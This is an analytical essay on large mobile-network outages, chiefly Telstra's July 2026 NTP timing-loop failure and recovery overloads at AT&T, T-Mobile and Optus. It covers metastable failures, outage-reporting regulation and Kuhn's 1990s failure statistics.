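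A machine with several time sources chooses among them mainly by how well they agree and how precise they are, though it also favours a low stratum. A low stratum means only that a server is close to a reference clock, not that the reference is right. *A timing glitch was behind Telstra's nationwide outage* (2026), an early analysis from the University of Technology Sydney, points out that each stratum 1 server passes its time, right or wrong, to every machine below it.

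### Six years of changes

The fullest account of the outage is Technology Audit Partners' *Findings Report on the July 8th Telstra Outage* (2026). Telstra commissioned it, and a senator had asked whether a firm chosen by Telstra would be independent enough. But the report's findings are severe, and they agree on most points with Telstra's evidence to a Senate committee in July.

In 2010 Telstra designed a sound hierarchy of time servers for its mobile core. Three stratum 1 sources at the National Measurement Institute, which keeps Australia's official time, supplied two stratum 2 servers in Sydney and Melbourne. These supplied three stratum 3 servers, in Sydney, Melbourne and Perth, which distributed the time to the rest of the core. Each stratum 3 server could use either stratum 2 server.

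Telstra replaced the ageing equipment in 2020. In the new chassis, the frame that holds the timing cards, a stratum 2 server could not pass the time to a stratum 3 server in the same frame. The stratum 3 servers in Melbourne and Sydney therefore each depended entirely on the stratum 2 server in the other city. Only Perth still had two sources. The new chassis also contained a GPS card, which engineers could switch to by hand if the other sources failed.

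A configuration change mattered at least as much. Under the old client-server arrangement, a server accepted time only from the sources the designers had placed above it. Telstra now allowed "peering", in which a server could use any source it found, including machines below it. Telstra knew that it had lost redundancy, but Technology Audit Partners found no evidence that anyone involved had recognised or investigated the risk from peering.

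By October 2025, the Melbourne stratum 3 server was losing its connection to Sydney several times a day. It had also appeared at stratum 5, which should have raised an alarm. A stratum 5 server takes its time from a stratum 4 machine, and the stratum 3 servers supplied the stratum 4 machines. Melbourne was therefore taking its time from the network's own clients, which engineers call a timing loop.

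The staff handling the case did not recognise the loop. To deal with the lost connection, they made the GPS card Melbourne's time source, which raised the server to stratum 1, the same level as the National Measurement Institute. The machines that took their time from it became stratum 2, and because peering was on, they could serve others at the same level as the intended stratum 2 servers in Sydney and Melbourne. Nobody opened a ticket to find out why the Sydney connection kept failing, or returned Melbourne to its intended design.

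### The restart at 2:50 am

GPS satellites broadcast the date as a week number of ten binary digits, which returns to 0 every 1,024 weeks, or about 19.6 years. A receiver has to work out which of these cycles it is in, and old firmware can get this wrong. The satellites' count last restarted in April 2019, but some receivers go wrong later. Hochstein (2026), in *Thoughts on the July 8th Telestra outage report*, gives the date for Telstra's model, the SSU 2000, as 18 September 2022.

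The Melbourne card was long past that date and had never received the firmware update. It still gave the right time, presumably because it had not restarted since then and had just kept counting. Then one of the chassis's backup power feeds failed, and technicians replaced the chassis on 8 July.

They powered it up at 2:50 am. The card reset and used the previous cycle, so it supplied a date 1,024 weeks in the past, which works out as 22 November 2006. The work had also switched off Melbourne's stratum 2 server, one of the two intended sources for the core. The Melbourne stratum 1 server began sending out the 2006 date.

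Telstra earlier gave evidence that the disruption began at 3:38 am, according to *CommsDay Story of the Week* (2026), two trade reports reprinted by the Australian telecommunications society TelSoc. The later report is probably the better source on the restart, which may be a different event from the one Telstra timed at 3:38 am.

### How one wrong clock can win a vote

A machine that consults several clocks accepts the time most of them give, which should protect it from a single bad clock. Technology Audit Partners reports that, because of the loops, the available time sources began to agree on 2006, and many of the core's machines accepted that year once a majority of the sources gave it.

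A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose Melbourne has the faulty GPS card and the National Measurement Institute has the right date. Two other servers, B and C, are peers:

- B listens to Melbourne and C.
- C listens to Melbourne, B and the institute.
- A machine in the mobile core listens to B, C and the institute.

Each takes the date that most of its sources give and breaks a tie in favour of the lowest stratum. At first every clock is right. Then Melbourne restarts:

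| Step | What happens | Melbourne | B | C | Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Melbourne restarts with the wrong date | 2006 | 2026 | 2026 | 2026 |
| 2 | B has one source for each date and follows Melbourne, which has the lower stratum | 2006 | 2006 | 2026 | 2026 |
| 3 | C has two sources for 2006 and one for 2026 | 2006 | 2006 | 2006 | 2026 |
| 4 | B checks again, and both of its sources now give 2006 | 2006 | 2006 | 2006 | 2026 |

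The core machine now has two sources for 2006 and one for 2026, so it accepts 2006. But B and C both got their dates from Melbourne's card, so the real count is one reference against one.

Step 4 shows the effect of the loop. In step 2, C's date was B's only evidence against 2006. C then changed its date partly because B had changed, and B received its own error back as confirmation. The order of the checks matters little, because if C checks first, it rejects 2006 by two to one only until B switches.

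Real NTP software uses a more elaborate rule than this, and Telstra's core had many more machines. In principle, each machine could also have checked the new time against its own clock, which had been right a moment earlier. A program that rejected any jump of more than a few minutes would have rejected one of almost 20 years, although a machine that had just restarted might have had no reliable time for comparison. Telstra's machines varied in how they handled the date, and not all of them failed.

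### What the wrong date did

At around 4 am, some of the Mobility Management Entities, the machines in the core network that register and track phones, began to reset. The resets disconnected some customers, and the remaining machines did not have the capacity to reconnect them all.

Other faults lasted longer than the shortage of capacity. Certificates became invalid, so devices failed to register. A signalling controller wrote the wrong date into the records of about 30,000 blocks of internet addresses, a few at a time, until Telstra restored the correct date. The wrong dates made the network reject access attempts from those addresses even when it had free capacity. Telstra first applied a workaround with its vendor's help and removed the bad entries later.

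Telstra told the Senate that the first phase of the outage affected about 45 percent of calls and data sessions on its mobile network at the peak. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported that 8.8 million phone users were affected, though the same article wrongly says the clock went back to 2009. The outage also disrupted payment terminals and trains. Most customers on monthly plans had service again by 12:12 pm, but the last problems weren't fixed until 11 July.

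During the outage, 58,835 calls to Triple Zero, Australia's emergency number, got through, and 604 failed calls led to welfare checks. Of those callers, 172 later reached the number through another company's network. In 335 cases the caller needed no help. Authorities could not reach 144 callers and passed their cases to the police. Telstra reported no known harm to any caller.

### The warnings and the maintenance work

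The manufacturer had issued warnings about the GPS card since 2020, according to iTnews' *Telstra sowed seeds for its July mobile outage in 2020*. Telstra told the Senate that it had found a notice from 2022 and a January 2026 reminder from its local supplier. It had originally judged the update unnecessary because the card was not the server's main source of time. That judgement was reasonable in 2022, but nobody revisited it after the card became Melbourne's main source in October 2025, about three months before the reminder.

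Vicki Brady, Telstra's chief executive, said that the outage might not have happened if Telstra had either installed the update or properly documented the October change. The update would have corrected the fault, but documentation would have helped only if somebody had read it and connected it with the supplier's warning.

The technicians who replaced the chassis followed the method of procedure, the written instructions for the change, but the instructions were inadequate. Telstra had rated the work level 5, its highest risk category, yet it approved the work locally and did not review the instructions thoroughly enough. Nobody checked beforehand what equipment and software were in place. A proper check would have been hard because there was no record of the server's configuration apart from the server itself.

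After the restart, nobody tested whether the server was giving the correct time, which was its main purpose. A test was probably the easiest way to limit the damage, because reading the date would have taken seconds and the first resets in the core came about 70 minutes after the restart.

Several problems then delayed the diagnosis. Alarms from the timing equipment did not appear in Telstra's standard monitoring tools, and only a few people checked them, during business hours. A large number of NTP alarms from elsewhere in the network reached Telstra at 4:20 am, but staff did not understand them. They could not find out what maintenance had taken place that night or whom to contact, and the two main timing engineers had gone on mandatory rest after the work. Telstra isolated the Melbourne server at 7:11 am, more than four hours after the restart.

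Technology Audit Partners also criticises Telstra for having too few timing specialists and too little curiosity when something looked wrong. It suspects that tight budgets contributed, but concedes that no documents supported the reports that they did. Brady told reporters that the 2020 design was different, not broken. Its six years without a disaster are weak evidence in its favour, because the loops caused damage only when a server in one of them had a badly wrong date.

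### What the investigation leaves unclear

Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software incidents, tried to reconstruct the failure from the published report and found important details missing. Hochstein has no special knowledge of mobile networks and labels guesses as such, but the report does omit those details.

The report has no diagrams, and Hochstein could not establish which timing servers the machines in the core consulted. This affects how much of the outage can be blamed on the voting. A machine that took its time only from Melbourne would have accepted the year 2006 without any majority. One that also used Sydney and Perth would have accepted it only if a second source was wrong too, so the loops were essential to the failure of those machines. Technology Audit Partners describes the majority but does not say how many machines were in either group.

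Hochstein also wondered why a stratum 2 server could not supply a stratum 3 server in the same chassis. This may be because the SSU 2000's timing module, according to the manual, does not pass traffic between its two network ports, so that an attack on one network cannot spread to the other. If so, a security feature removed half of the time sources in two cities. Telstra could not confirm to iTnews that it had replaced the chassis in both cities. Nobody has publicly explained why Melbourne kept losing its connection to Sydney, the problem that led to the use of the GPS card.

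### How to tell whether copies are independent

Telstra stressed to the Senate that a lack of geographic redundancy had not caused the outage, since it had timing servers in Melbourne, Sydney and Perth. This is true, but the more than 2,500 kilometres between Melbourne and Perth only protect against local damage such as a fire, not against an error that arrives as a valid message.

Technology Audit Partners calls services on which a whole network depends "sovereign functions", while Telstra calls them "common failure mode functions". They include timing and the systems that route internet traffic, look up and assign addresses, and check software licences. The consultancy argues that neither spare equipment nor geographic separation is enough for these functions, because they run across the entire network. It recommends that Telstra list them, give each a clear owner, and apply its strictest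 design review and change control to them. In *What we've learned from the external investigation of our July outage*, Telstra accepts the findings and describes a review of its other critical functions.

A list helps only if it is complete, and Telstra's omitted timing. A more general method is to trace each copy back to its program, the supplier of its latest update, and the original source of its data. Copies that share an origin count as one for any fault in that origin. Tracing would have led from systems on both coasts to one DSC patch in 1991, and from a majority of clocks to one GPS card in 2026. The same test applies to people who check each other's work against the same wrong document, and to AI models that make the same errors.

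Engineers discussed a version of this question on an Australian network operators' mailing list in the week after the outage. Citing published guidance on NTP, Mark Smith (2026) argued in *Telstra outage?* that five servers might have protected Telstra even if all had the same long-standing fault. He reasoned that they would have restarted at different times, so the others would have outvoted the first to fail and given Telstra time to act. A reply in the same thread (*Telstra outage?*, 2026) objected that devices made at the same time would probably have failed at about the same time.

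The later findings support Smith on one point, since only one card restarted that night. But the wrong date still reached a majority of the servers, because servers that had no fault passed it on. Five servers would have helped if each had taken its time from a separate reference and ignored the others, but five that took their time from one another in a loop might have done no better than three.

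Complete independence is expensive and sometimes impossible. A telephone company can buy signal transfer points from two manufacturers, but its engineers then have to understand both, and the machines still have to exchange messages correctly. Timing is harder to make independent because all the machines in a network need the same time. Telstra could have used more time references, but the servers would still have had to select a single date and send it to the whole network.

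## Protective shutdowns and overload during recovery

Recovery overload occurs when demand created by an outage keeps a network down after the original fault is gone. Callers try again and phones have to re-register, and these requests can arrive faster than the network can serve them. Telstra experienced some recovery overload in July 2026, when the remaining machines in its core could not reconnect all the phones that others had dropped.

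In the cascade of January 1990, AT&T's switches repeatedly disabled one another because they all ran a defective program. A recovery overload can happen even when every machine works and every setting is correct, because more work arrives than the machines can handle. The two kinds of failure can occur together, since an overloaded machine may pass its work to a neighbour and overload that too.

On 15 June 2020, a 12-minute fault at T-Mobile led to an outage of more than 12 hours. A fibre link failed in the south-east at 12:33 pm Eastern time, and a routing mistake sent its traffic to a router that could not carry it, which cut off the Atlanta area. Phones there tried to register over Wi-Fi instead. According to the FCC, a software error kept sending each phone's attempts to the registration node it had last used, which was now unreachable, so the phones kept retrying. The link came back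 by itself at 12:45, but by then the registration system was congested. Engineers who suspected the link shut it down, which recreated the original fault. They then needed an hour to restore it because their remote tools relied on the paths they had disabled. Overload controls passed the excess registrations to other regions, and by about 3 pm registrations were failing nationwide. T-Mobile recovered by allowing fewer retries, adding registration nodes, restarting congested equipment and turning off the overload controls. At least 41 percent of calls failed during the outage, and so did 23,621 calls to 911.

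### Metastable failures

Computer scientists call this pattern a metastable failure. Haeberlen (2025) points out in *Modeling Metastability* that a metastable failure, unlike an ordinary overload, continues after the extra demand ends. In *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) drew on years of experience with large computer systems to describe these failures, and remarked that they are much easier to explain in hindsight than to predict. Brooker (2021), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, praised the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, because people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew the problem well.

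*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes the stages of a metastable failure. A system is stable if its load is low enough for it to recover from a temporary overload by itself. It is vulnerable if it can handle its normal load but might not recover from an overload. A trigger pushes a vulnerable system into overload, and a sustaining effect keeps it there after the trigger has gone. At T-Mobile, the trigger was the broken link and the sustaining effect was the repeated registration attempts.

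Companies run vulnerable systems on purpose because they are cheaper. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a database can answer 300 requests a second. Adding a cache, which stores recent answers and handles 90 percent of requests, lets the system serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails, all 3,000 requests go to the database. If the database has to refill the cache, it may be too busy to do so.

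A return to normal demand is usually not enough to end an overload of this kind. Charapko (2024), who worked on both papers, gives the example of a system that can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 750. Once it has failed, its operators have to cut the load below 500 before it recovers. These numbers would fit a system whose clients resend each unanswered request once. Retries would then raise a load of 750 to 1,500, which exceeds the system's capacity, and a load of 500 to 1,000, which just matches it.

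Huang and colleagues collected 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, one from inside Twitter and the rest from a search of hundreds of public incident reports. Retries sustained more than half of the publicly reported failures, and engineers reduced the load directly in over 55 percent. The researchers used heavy load reduction as one of the signs of a metastable failure, which makes the second figure less informative. Their cases come from cloud and internet companies, not telephone networks.

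*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a server that can handle 35 requests per time step and whose clients send 30. Clients resend any request that isn't answered within four steps, which is sensible for each client on its own. After a short surge in demand, the server catches up. After a longer one, the backlog grows without limit even though the clients are back to 30 new requests per step, because the server spends its time on repeats, including repeats of requests it has already served.

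Two changes fixed the simulated system. One was exponential back-off, in which a client waits longer after each failed attempt. The other was serving first requests before repeats, which Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer because it avoids the long waits of back-off. Prioritizing first requests would probably help less with mobile phones, because registration is an exchange of several messages, and by the time the network reached a first request from an hour ago, the phone would have given up on it.

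### AT&T Mobility, 22 February 2024

At 2:42 am Central time, during a routine maintenance window, an employee of AT&T's mobile company put new equipment into service to expand the network. Another employee had misconfigured it. The next device down the line lacked a control that would have contained the error, and passed the traffic further into the network. This triggered "protect mode", an automatic safeguard that disconnected the systems handling voice and 5G data from the radio towers. At 2:45 am, AT&T's network disconnected every phone using it nationwide.

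AT&T took nearly two hours to roll back the change. All the phones then tried to register at once, and the FCC found that their attempts far exceeded what AT&T's systems could handle. Engineers spent the morning turning off access to congested systems and rebooting equipment. Registrations returned to normal at 12:30 pm, almost eight hours after the rollback, and some calls kept failing for several hours after that.

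The outage affected more than 125 million devices and blocked more than 92 million voice calls. It also blocked more than 25,000 calls to 911 centres. Unregistered phones could still reach 911 if they had attached to another carrier's tower, but not if they had attached to one of AT&T's.

AT&T's procedures required a colleague to review the configuration, but nobody did, and nothing stopped the second employee from loading the change without that review. Laboratory tests had not revealed the misconfiguration or its possible effect on the network. The FCC also faulted the tests after installation. Better ones could hardly have prevented an outage that began within three minutes, but they might have led the engineers to the cause sooner.

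In the FCC's view, the right control on the downstream equipment would have prevented the outage. Within 48 hours, AT&T searched its network for other equipment without that control and added the control where it was missing. The FCC also criticized the recovery more generally, because AT&T had set up its network to disconnect everyone in an emergency without preparing for them to reconnect.

It is hard to tell whether this was a metastable failure in the strict sense, because the FCC does not report how many registration attempts arrived each second or how many succeeded. Repeated attempts may have kept the system down, or AT&T's equipment may simply have taken that long to process 125 million registrations.

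### How long it takes to register 125 million phones

To register 125 million phones in ten hours, or 36,000 seconds, a network has to complete

125,000,000 / 36,000 ≈ 3,500 registrations a second.

A network with exactly this capacity needs ten hours even if it wastes no work. But if every unregistered phone tries once a minute, the attempts arrive at a rate of

125,000,000 / 60 ≈ 2.1 million a second,

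or 600 for every one the network can complete. The capacity and the retry interval are invented, since AT&T has published neither.

Turning away an attempt also takes some work. Let *C* be the number of registrations the network could complete each second if it did nothing else, *N* the number of phones still waiting, and *c* the work of one refusal as a fraction of the work of one registration. Refusals then use up about *cN*/60 of the capacity, and the number of phones that register each second is roughly

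*C* − *cN*/60.

The result depends heavily on *c*:

| Work of one refusal (*c*) | Registrations a second at the start | Time until all phones are back |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,500 | 10 hours |
| 1/1,000 of a registration | 1,400 | 15 hours |
| 1/500 of a registration | 0 | Never |

In the middle row, refusals take up 60 percent of the capacity at first. As phones register, the network has fewer to refuse, and recovery speeds up. In the last row, refusals would need more capacity than the network has, so no phone registers and the number waiting never falls. The original fault is gone and all the equipment works, but the network stays down until somebody reduces the load or adds capacity.

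Phones can reduce the load by waiting a random time between attempts. If a refusal uses 1/500 as much capacity as a registration, as in the last row, and each phone waits an hour on average, about 35,000 attempts arrive each second. Refusing them takes only 2 percent of the capacity, and all the phones are back in slightly over ten hours. The delay has to be random, because phones that all waited exactly an hour would all return together. Exponential back-off can produce such long waits automatically, since a one-minute wait doubled six times is 64 minutes. However, a phone that has just begun a long wait stays without service even if the network has room for it.

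The network can achieve the same effect by limiting admissions. Suppose it divides the phones into 25 groups of 5 million and admits one group at a time. The admitted group makes about 83,000 attempts a second at first, and refusals take up 5 percent of the capacity. Each group needs about 25 minutes to register, so all 25 are registered again in a little over ten hours. This works only if something in front of the registration system, such as the base stations, holds back the other groups without using any of that system's capacity.

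AT&T did something similar for FirstNet, the network it runs for police, firefighters and other emergency workers. It restored FirstNet's equipment first, by 5 am, and FirstNet registrations were near normal soon afterwards. In a statement quoted in Urgent Communications' *FCC report outlines cause of AT&T's February outage, impact on FirstNet*, the company credited FirstNet's separate core for this recovery. The separate core had not protected FirstNet from the shutdown, though, and when the article appeared, neither AT&T nor the FirstNet Authority had explained why.

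Neither delays nor admission limits can bring the phones back in less than ten hours. A faster recovery requires more capacity, which the FCC thought AT&T should have had. In the model, even the network in the last row recovers in under eight hours if its capacity is doubled. But most of the added equipment would sit idle except after a nationwide disconnection.

### Optus, 8 November 2023

The Australian carrier Optus lost its whole network at 4:05 am on 8 November 2023, affecting an estimated 10.2 million subscribers. Recovery was slow because engineers had to restart the equipment by hand. Public accounts of the recovery do not include any overload from large numbers of phones reconnecting at once.

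Routers exchange information about which internet addresses they can reach, but each can store only a limited amount. Many therefore have a preset limit at which they disconnect to protect themselves. That night Singtel was upgrading software on its international exchange. According to Senate evidence recorded in the Parliament of Australia's *The Optus network outage*, the upgrade took one of Optus's links out of use, and the routing information arrived over another link with a different configuration. Far more addresses than usual spread through the network, and about 90 routers at the edge of Optus's core exceeded their limits and disconnected.

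Optus first blamed the changes in routing information. Singtel replied that its upgrade was not the root cause, and Optus then identified the routers' default limits as the cause, according to iTnews' *Optus outage blamed on edge router default settings*. Cisco, the manufacturer, said only that the routers had "performed as configured". Kelly Bayer Rosmarin, Optus's chief executive, told the Senate that the company's team had not known about the fail-safe.

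iTnews' *Optus had not contemplated an outage as big as November 8* reported that Optus had several sites, several routes between cities and spare equipment, but all of this depended on the edge routers. Moving customers to rival networks would probably not have worked either. Optus told the Senate that the other networks could not have verified its customers' identities while its core was down, and might not have had the capacity for them.

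Staff began a hard reboot of the network at about 10:30 am, more than six hours after the failure. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Optus' response to the network outage*, they had to manually restart around 100 devices at 14 locations. By 4 pm, 99 percent of customers had service again.

Optus first reported that 229 calls to Triple Zero had failed. In January 2024 it raised the figure to at least 2,697, explaining that someone had used a wrong setting when searching its records. The company had used the original list of failed calls to decide which callers to check on, so it had not checked on the others.

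### Should a network shut itself down?

Some automatic shutdowns are useful. When a radio tower loses its connection to the core network, it can take itself off the air, which engineers call wilting. Nearby phones then look for another carrier's tower to use for emergency calls. Optus's 4G and 5G towers did this in 2023, but some of its 3G equipment stayed on the air. A government review concluded that some phones had therefore remained attached to Optus towers that could not carry their calls to Triple Zero. These callers would have been better off if more of the network had shut down. The review also recommended regular tests of whether phones can reach Triple Zero, and the government accepted all 18 of its recommendations, according to the Australian Department of Infrastructure.

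Speed is another reason for automatic protection. AT&T's faulty equipment had been in service for three minutes when protect mode cut the connections, which is too little time for people to notice a problem, understand it and agree on what to do. The July 2022 outage at the Canadian carrier Rogers illustrates what can happen without such protection. According to the *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability*, which Xona Partners wrote for Canada's telecommunications regulator, the CRTC, a flood of routing information hit core routers that had no overload limits, and they crashed within minutes.

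Rogers and Optus received similar floods, and both lost service nationwide. Optus, whose routers disconnected when they reached preset limits, took about 12 hours to recover, while Rogers, whose routers crashed, took more than 16. The difference is weak evidence that a deliberate disconnection is easier to recover from than a crash, because the networks and repairs differed in many other ways. The outages more strongly suggest that limits like those at Optus do little for customers when every router reaches them at once.

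A limit that protects each router may still cause the whole network to fail. If one router out of 90 disconnects to protect itself, the other 89 carry its traffic. But if all 90 have the same limit and receive the same information, they all disconnect and nobody has service, which is a common-mode failure caused by the safeguard itself.

Protective shutdowns also add to the work of recovery. If AT&T's network had kept half of its phones connected, only the other half would have needed to register again. Nobody outside AT&T can say whether that was possible. The FCC writes that protect mode was meant to keep serious failures from spreading to other systems, but it does not estimate what the faulty equipment would have done if the network had stayed up. Without that estimate, one cannot conclude from the outage that protect mode was a mistake.

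Both companies later added protection closer to the source of the trouble. AT&T put controls on the equipment next to any faulty element, and Optus reconfigured its gateways so that large changes in routing information would not spread inward. Such a safeguard can block one bad input and leave customers connected, but it has to detect the particular error. A general shutdown also works against errors nobody has foreseen. A network can have both, with the general shutdown as a last resort.

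After a protective shutdown, a carrier needs a tested way to restore service. T-Mobile built a separate channel for controlling its routers during an outage, so that engineers could reverse their own mistakes faster. It also cut the number of registration retries it allowed from four to two. But no carrier can disconnect 125 million customers to test its recovery. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining mathematical models of queues with simulations and emulated services to predict which conditions make a service vulnerable. A carrier could use the same approach to estimate how its registration system would cope if every phone tried to reconnect at once.

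Modelling an event still depends on someone thinking of it first. Optus regularly ran 42 tests of its backup arrangements and had simulated the loss of a whole state, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Risk and resiliency*. It completed a major review of its network architecture in October 2023, a month before the outage. Bayer Rosmarin told the Senate that none of the company's reviews had identified the risk that 90 routers would shut themselves down at once.

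## What outage records show about software, people and recovery

Other companies' outages can reveal risks that a company's own reviews miss, but only if the company hears about them. The FCC concluded that local telephone companies could have avoided or at least limited the signalling failures of summer 1991 by sharing what they knew about technical problems, according to the Los Angeles Times. No company had officially notified the others, and American operators also knew little about similar failures abroad.

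Nobody knew how common large outages were, and GAO found that even the FCC had no count. In the autumn of 1991, an AT&T outage in New York City cut lines that air traffic controllers depended on, and airlines cancelled or delayed 1,174 flights. In February 1992, the FCC adopted a rule requiring telephone companies to report any outage of 30 minutes or more that affected at least 50,000 customers.

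Reporting began on 6 April 1992. According to the Outage Reporting and Customer Notification Team (1996), an industry group that advised the FCC, carriers voluntarily lowered the reporting threshold to 30,000 customers that June, and the FCC later wrote that figure into its rules. In each final report, carriers had to identify the root cause of the outage and assess whether any recommended practice would have helped. The team thought the quick circulation of these reports was probably the most useful thing the industry's reliability committee did.

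By 2004 the industry had drawn up more than 700 recommended practices, and it used new outage reports to check and revise them. This doesn't prove that reporting made networks more reliable, since there was no comparable network without it. The evidence that reporting had to be compulsory is better. In 1996 mobile carriers, which the rule did not cover, generally told nobody outside their own corporate groups about their outages. When the FCC later asked them and other exempt companies to report voluntarily, fewer than three dozen enrolled, and most of their reports left critical fields blank.

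### Confidential reports and the Verizon outage

The FCC's *New Part 4 of the Commission's Rules Concerning Disruptions to Communications* (2004) extended mandatory outage reporting to mobile, cable and satellite companies. For outages of at least 30 minutes, it also set a common reporting threshold of 900,000 user-minutes, equivalent to 30,000 people losing service for half an hour.

The same order made the reports confidential. Until then anyone could read them, and the FCC had praised public access for letting companies learn from one another. But the Department of Homeland Security and most of the companies that commented argued that terrorists could use the reports to plan attacks, and the FCC agreed.

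The argument is strong for some reports, such as one describing a cable with no alternative route, which would help a saboteur. The order also requires confidentiality for a report of a programming mistake that the manufacturer has already corrected. That report would help a saboteur much less, and it would help any company that had not yet installed the correction.

The FCC still publishes investigations of some large outages, including AT&T Mobility's in 2024. For other outages, the public depends on what the company chooses to disclose. On 14 January 2026 Verizon, the largest American mobile carrier, had an outage that lasted at least ten hours and affected millions of customers, according to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Seeks Information* (2026). Many phones showed "SOS". Verizon announced at 10:15 pm that it had resolved the outage, advised customers who still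 had trouble to restart their phones, and offered each affected customer a $20 credit.

Verizon blamed a "software issue", promised a full review and said it had no indication of a cyberattack, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Verizon Says Major Outage Caused by 'Software Issue'* (2026). Two days after the outage, the House Committee on Homeland Security complained in its *Letter to Verizon* (2026) that the company had not sufficiently explained the cause. The FCC opened an inquiry on 28 January and asked the public about the outage's effects, especially on 911 calls. It does not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026.

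Verizon's phrase "software issue" could mean a programming mistake, a good update installed badly, or a small fault followed by an overload during recovery. Each calls for a different precaution, and another carrier with the same equipment cannot tell from Verizon's statement whether it is at risk. That carrier may have learned more privately, from Verizon or a shared supplier, but outsiders cannot check that.

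In the European Union, national regulators report serious incidents to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which keeps a public database that omits the country and the company. Readers can therefore count causes but cannot follow up a particular failure. American records have another gap, because companies did not have to report outages of internet service, according to the FCC's *Incident Report* (2021) on an earlier Verizon failure.

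### Kuhn's count of 303 outages

The public reports of the 1990s made possible the best-known study of why telephone networks fail, Kuhn's *Sources of Failure in the Public Switched Telephone Network* (1997). Kuhn sorted the outages that companies reported from April 1992 to March 1994 by cause. The study covered two full years so that seasonal changes in calling would not distort the results. Kuhn measured the size of outages in customer-minutes, the number of customers affected multiplied by the length of the outage in minutes. An outage of 20 minutes for 10,000 customers counts as 200,000 customer-minutes, while one of 30 minutes for 1,000 customers counts as 30,000.

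| Cause | Outages | Average customers | Average minutes | Customer-minutes (millions) | Share of customer-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overloads | 18 | 276,760 | 1,124 | 7,527 | 44% |
| Acts of nature | 32 | 159,000 | 828 | 3,124 | 18% |
| Errors by outsiders | 73 | 83,936 | 360 | 2,416 | 14% |
| Errors by company staff | 77 | 182,060 | 149 | 2,349 | 14% |
| Hardware faults | 56 | 95,690 | 160 | 1,211 | 7% |
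| Software faults | 44 | 118,200 | 119 | 356 | 2% |
| Vandalism | 3 | 85,930 | 456 | 111 | 1% |

Kuhn had not expected software to cause so little disruption in a network that depended on it so heavily. Software faults caused about one in seven outages, but they accounted for fewer lost customer-minutes than any other cause except vandalism. Most errors by outsiders were cable cuts.

The overload figure is the least reliable. An overloaded exchange keeps the calls already in progress and accepts some new ones, but companies reported every customer the exchange served as affected. A cut cable, by contrast, disconnects everyone who depends on it. Kuhn also regarded overloads as a tradeoff the companies had knowingly accepted, since more capacity would have prevented most of them. Excluding overloads raises the software share from 2 percent to just under 4.

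Companies sometimes left the time zone or "a.m." or "p.m." out of their outage reports, and they may have counted customers differently. Kuhn excluded one report, on an undersea cable to Alaska, because it was unclear whether customers had lost service for two weeks or only until the company switched to a satellite.

Kuhn also writes that the network's availability in these years was better than 99.999 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the table. At that level, the average customer would lose less than about 10.5 minutes of service in two years. The outages in the table total 17,093 million customer-minutes. Even divided among the 187.5 million wireline users that the FCC counted at the end of 2002, when the country had more lines than in the years Kuhn studied, that is 91 minutes each. Availability was therefore about 99.99 percent, or 99.995 percent without overloads. Kuhn may have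 used another measure but doesn't explain the calculation in the article.

Of the 44 software outages, 31 happened in what Kuhn calls recovery mode, when the software was dealing with an earlier problem. These 31 account for 71 percent of the customer-minutes lost to software faults. Since a network spends very little of its time recovering, its software was far more likely to cause an outage in an hour of recovery than in an hour of normal operation. This fits the collapse of January 1990, in which the faulty code ran only after a neighbouring switch had returned to service.

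The outages in recovery mode were shorter, though, averaging 87 minutes compared with 188 for those in normal operation. Kuhn doesn't explain the difference. Engineers may already have been working on the earlier problem. Some recovery-mode outages are also hard to classify, because a hardware fault may have come first and the outage would not have happened without it.

### Staff errors in software work

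Kuhn counted an outage as a software failure only if the program itself was wrong. If somebody installed a correct program incorrectly, the outage went under errors by company staff. Three kinds of staff error concerned software:

| Staff error | Outages | Customer-minutes (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched software versions | 13 | 189.2 |
| Mistakes in maintenance or upgrades | 8 | 871.2 |
| Wrong data entry | 10 | 69.3 |
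| Total | 31 | 1,129.7 |

These errors caused the loss of about three times as many customer-minutes as faults in the programs, although there were fewer of them. Together the two groups account for almost 9 percent of all customer-minutes lost, or 38 percent of those lost to causes that Kuhn treated as within the companies' control (staff errors, hardware and software). A company that set its priorities by the 2 percent figure for program faults alone would overlook most of the software-related losses, which came from errors in changing and running the software.

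However, the factor of three depends on very few events. The eight outages from maintenance and upgrades make up 77 percent of the staff-error total. The remaining staff errors total 258.5 million customer-minutes, fewer than the software faults. One very large upgrade failure among the eight could account for much of the difference.

European figures from 30 years later are similar. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024*, ENISA's annual summary (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025), attributes 515 million lost user-hours to faulty software changes and updates, and 142 million to software bugs classed as system failures. The ratio is again between three and four to one. The categories differ from Kuhn's, since a "faulty change" may include an update that was defective, and one incident can have several causes. Still, both sets of records, from different technologies and continents,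 suggest that changes to software do more damage than faults that surface without a change.

### Why two years are too short

No national software collapse happened during the two years Kuhn studied. The 44 software outages in the study affected about 5.2 million customers in total. On 26 June 1991, nine months before the first report in Kuhn's data, the signalling failures around Washington and in Los Angeles affected 8 million customers. Based on the durations reported at the time, those failures amounted to about 2,940 million customer-minutes, eight times Kuhn's two-year total for software.

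A nine-hour outage for ten million customers would cost

10,000,000 × 540 = 5,400 million customer-minutes,

about 15 times Kuhn's software total. If it had happened in Kuhn's period, software's share would have been 26 percent instead of 2.

Such an outage can matter even if it is rare. Ordinary software faults in Kuhn's data caused about 178 million customer-minutes of disruption a year. A collapse that caused 5,400 million once every 30 years would add an average of 180 million a year, doubling the long-run total. If collapses came at random at that rate, about 94 percent of two-year periods would contain none. Most researchers who studied such a network for two years would therefore find, correctly, that software had caused little downtime in that period, but they would underestimate the long-run average by half.

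GAO's survey covers 1990 and 1991, a period that did include collapses. Software problems caused 198 of the 1,006 outages but accounted for 37 million of the 69.3 million customers affected, or 53 percent. The comparable share in Kuhn's data is about 13 percent. A single outage in 1990, almost certainly AT&T's, accounts for 21.7 million of GAO's 37 million. Without it, software's share falls to 32 percent, still well above Kuhn's.

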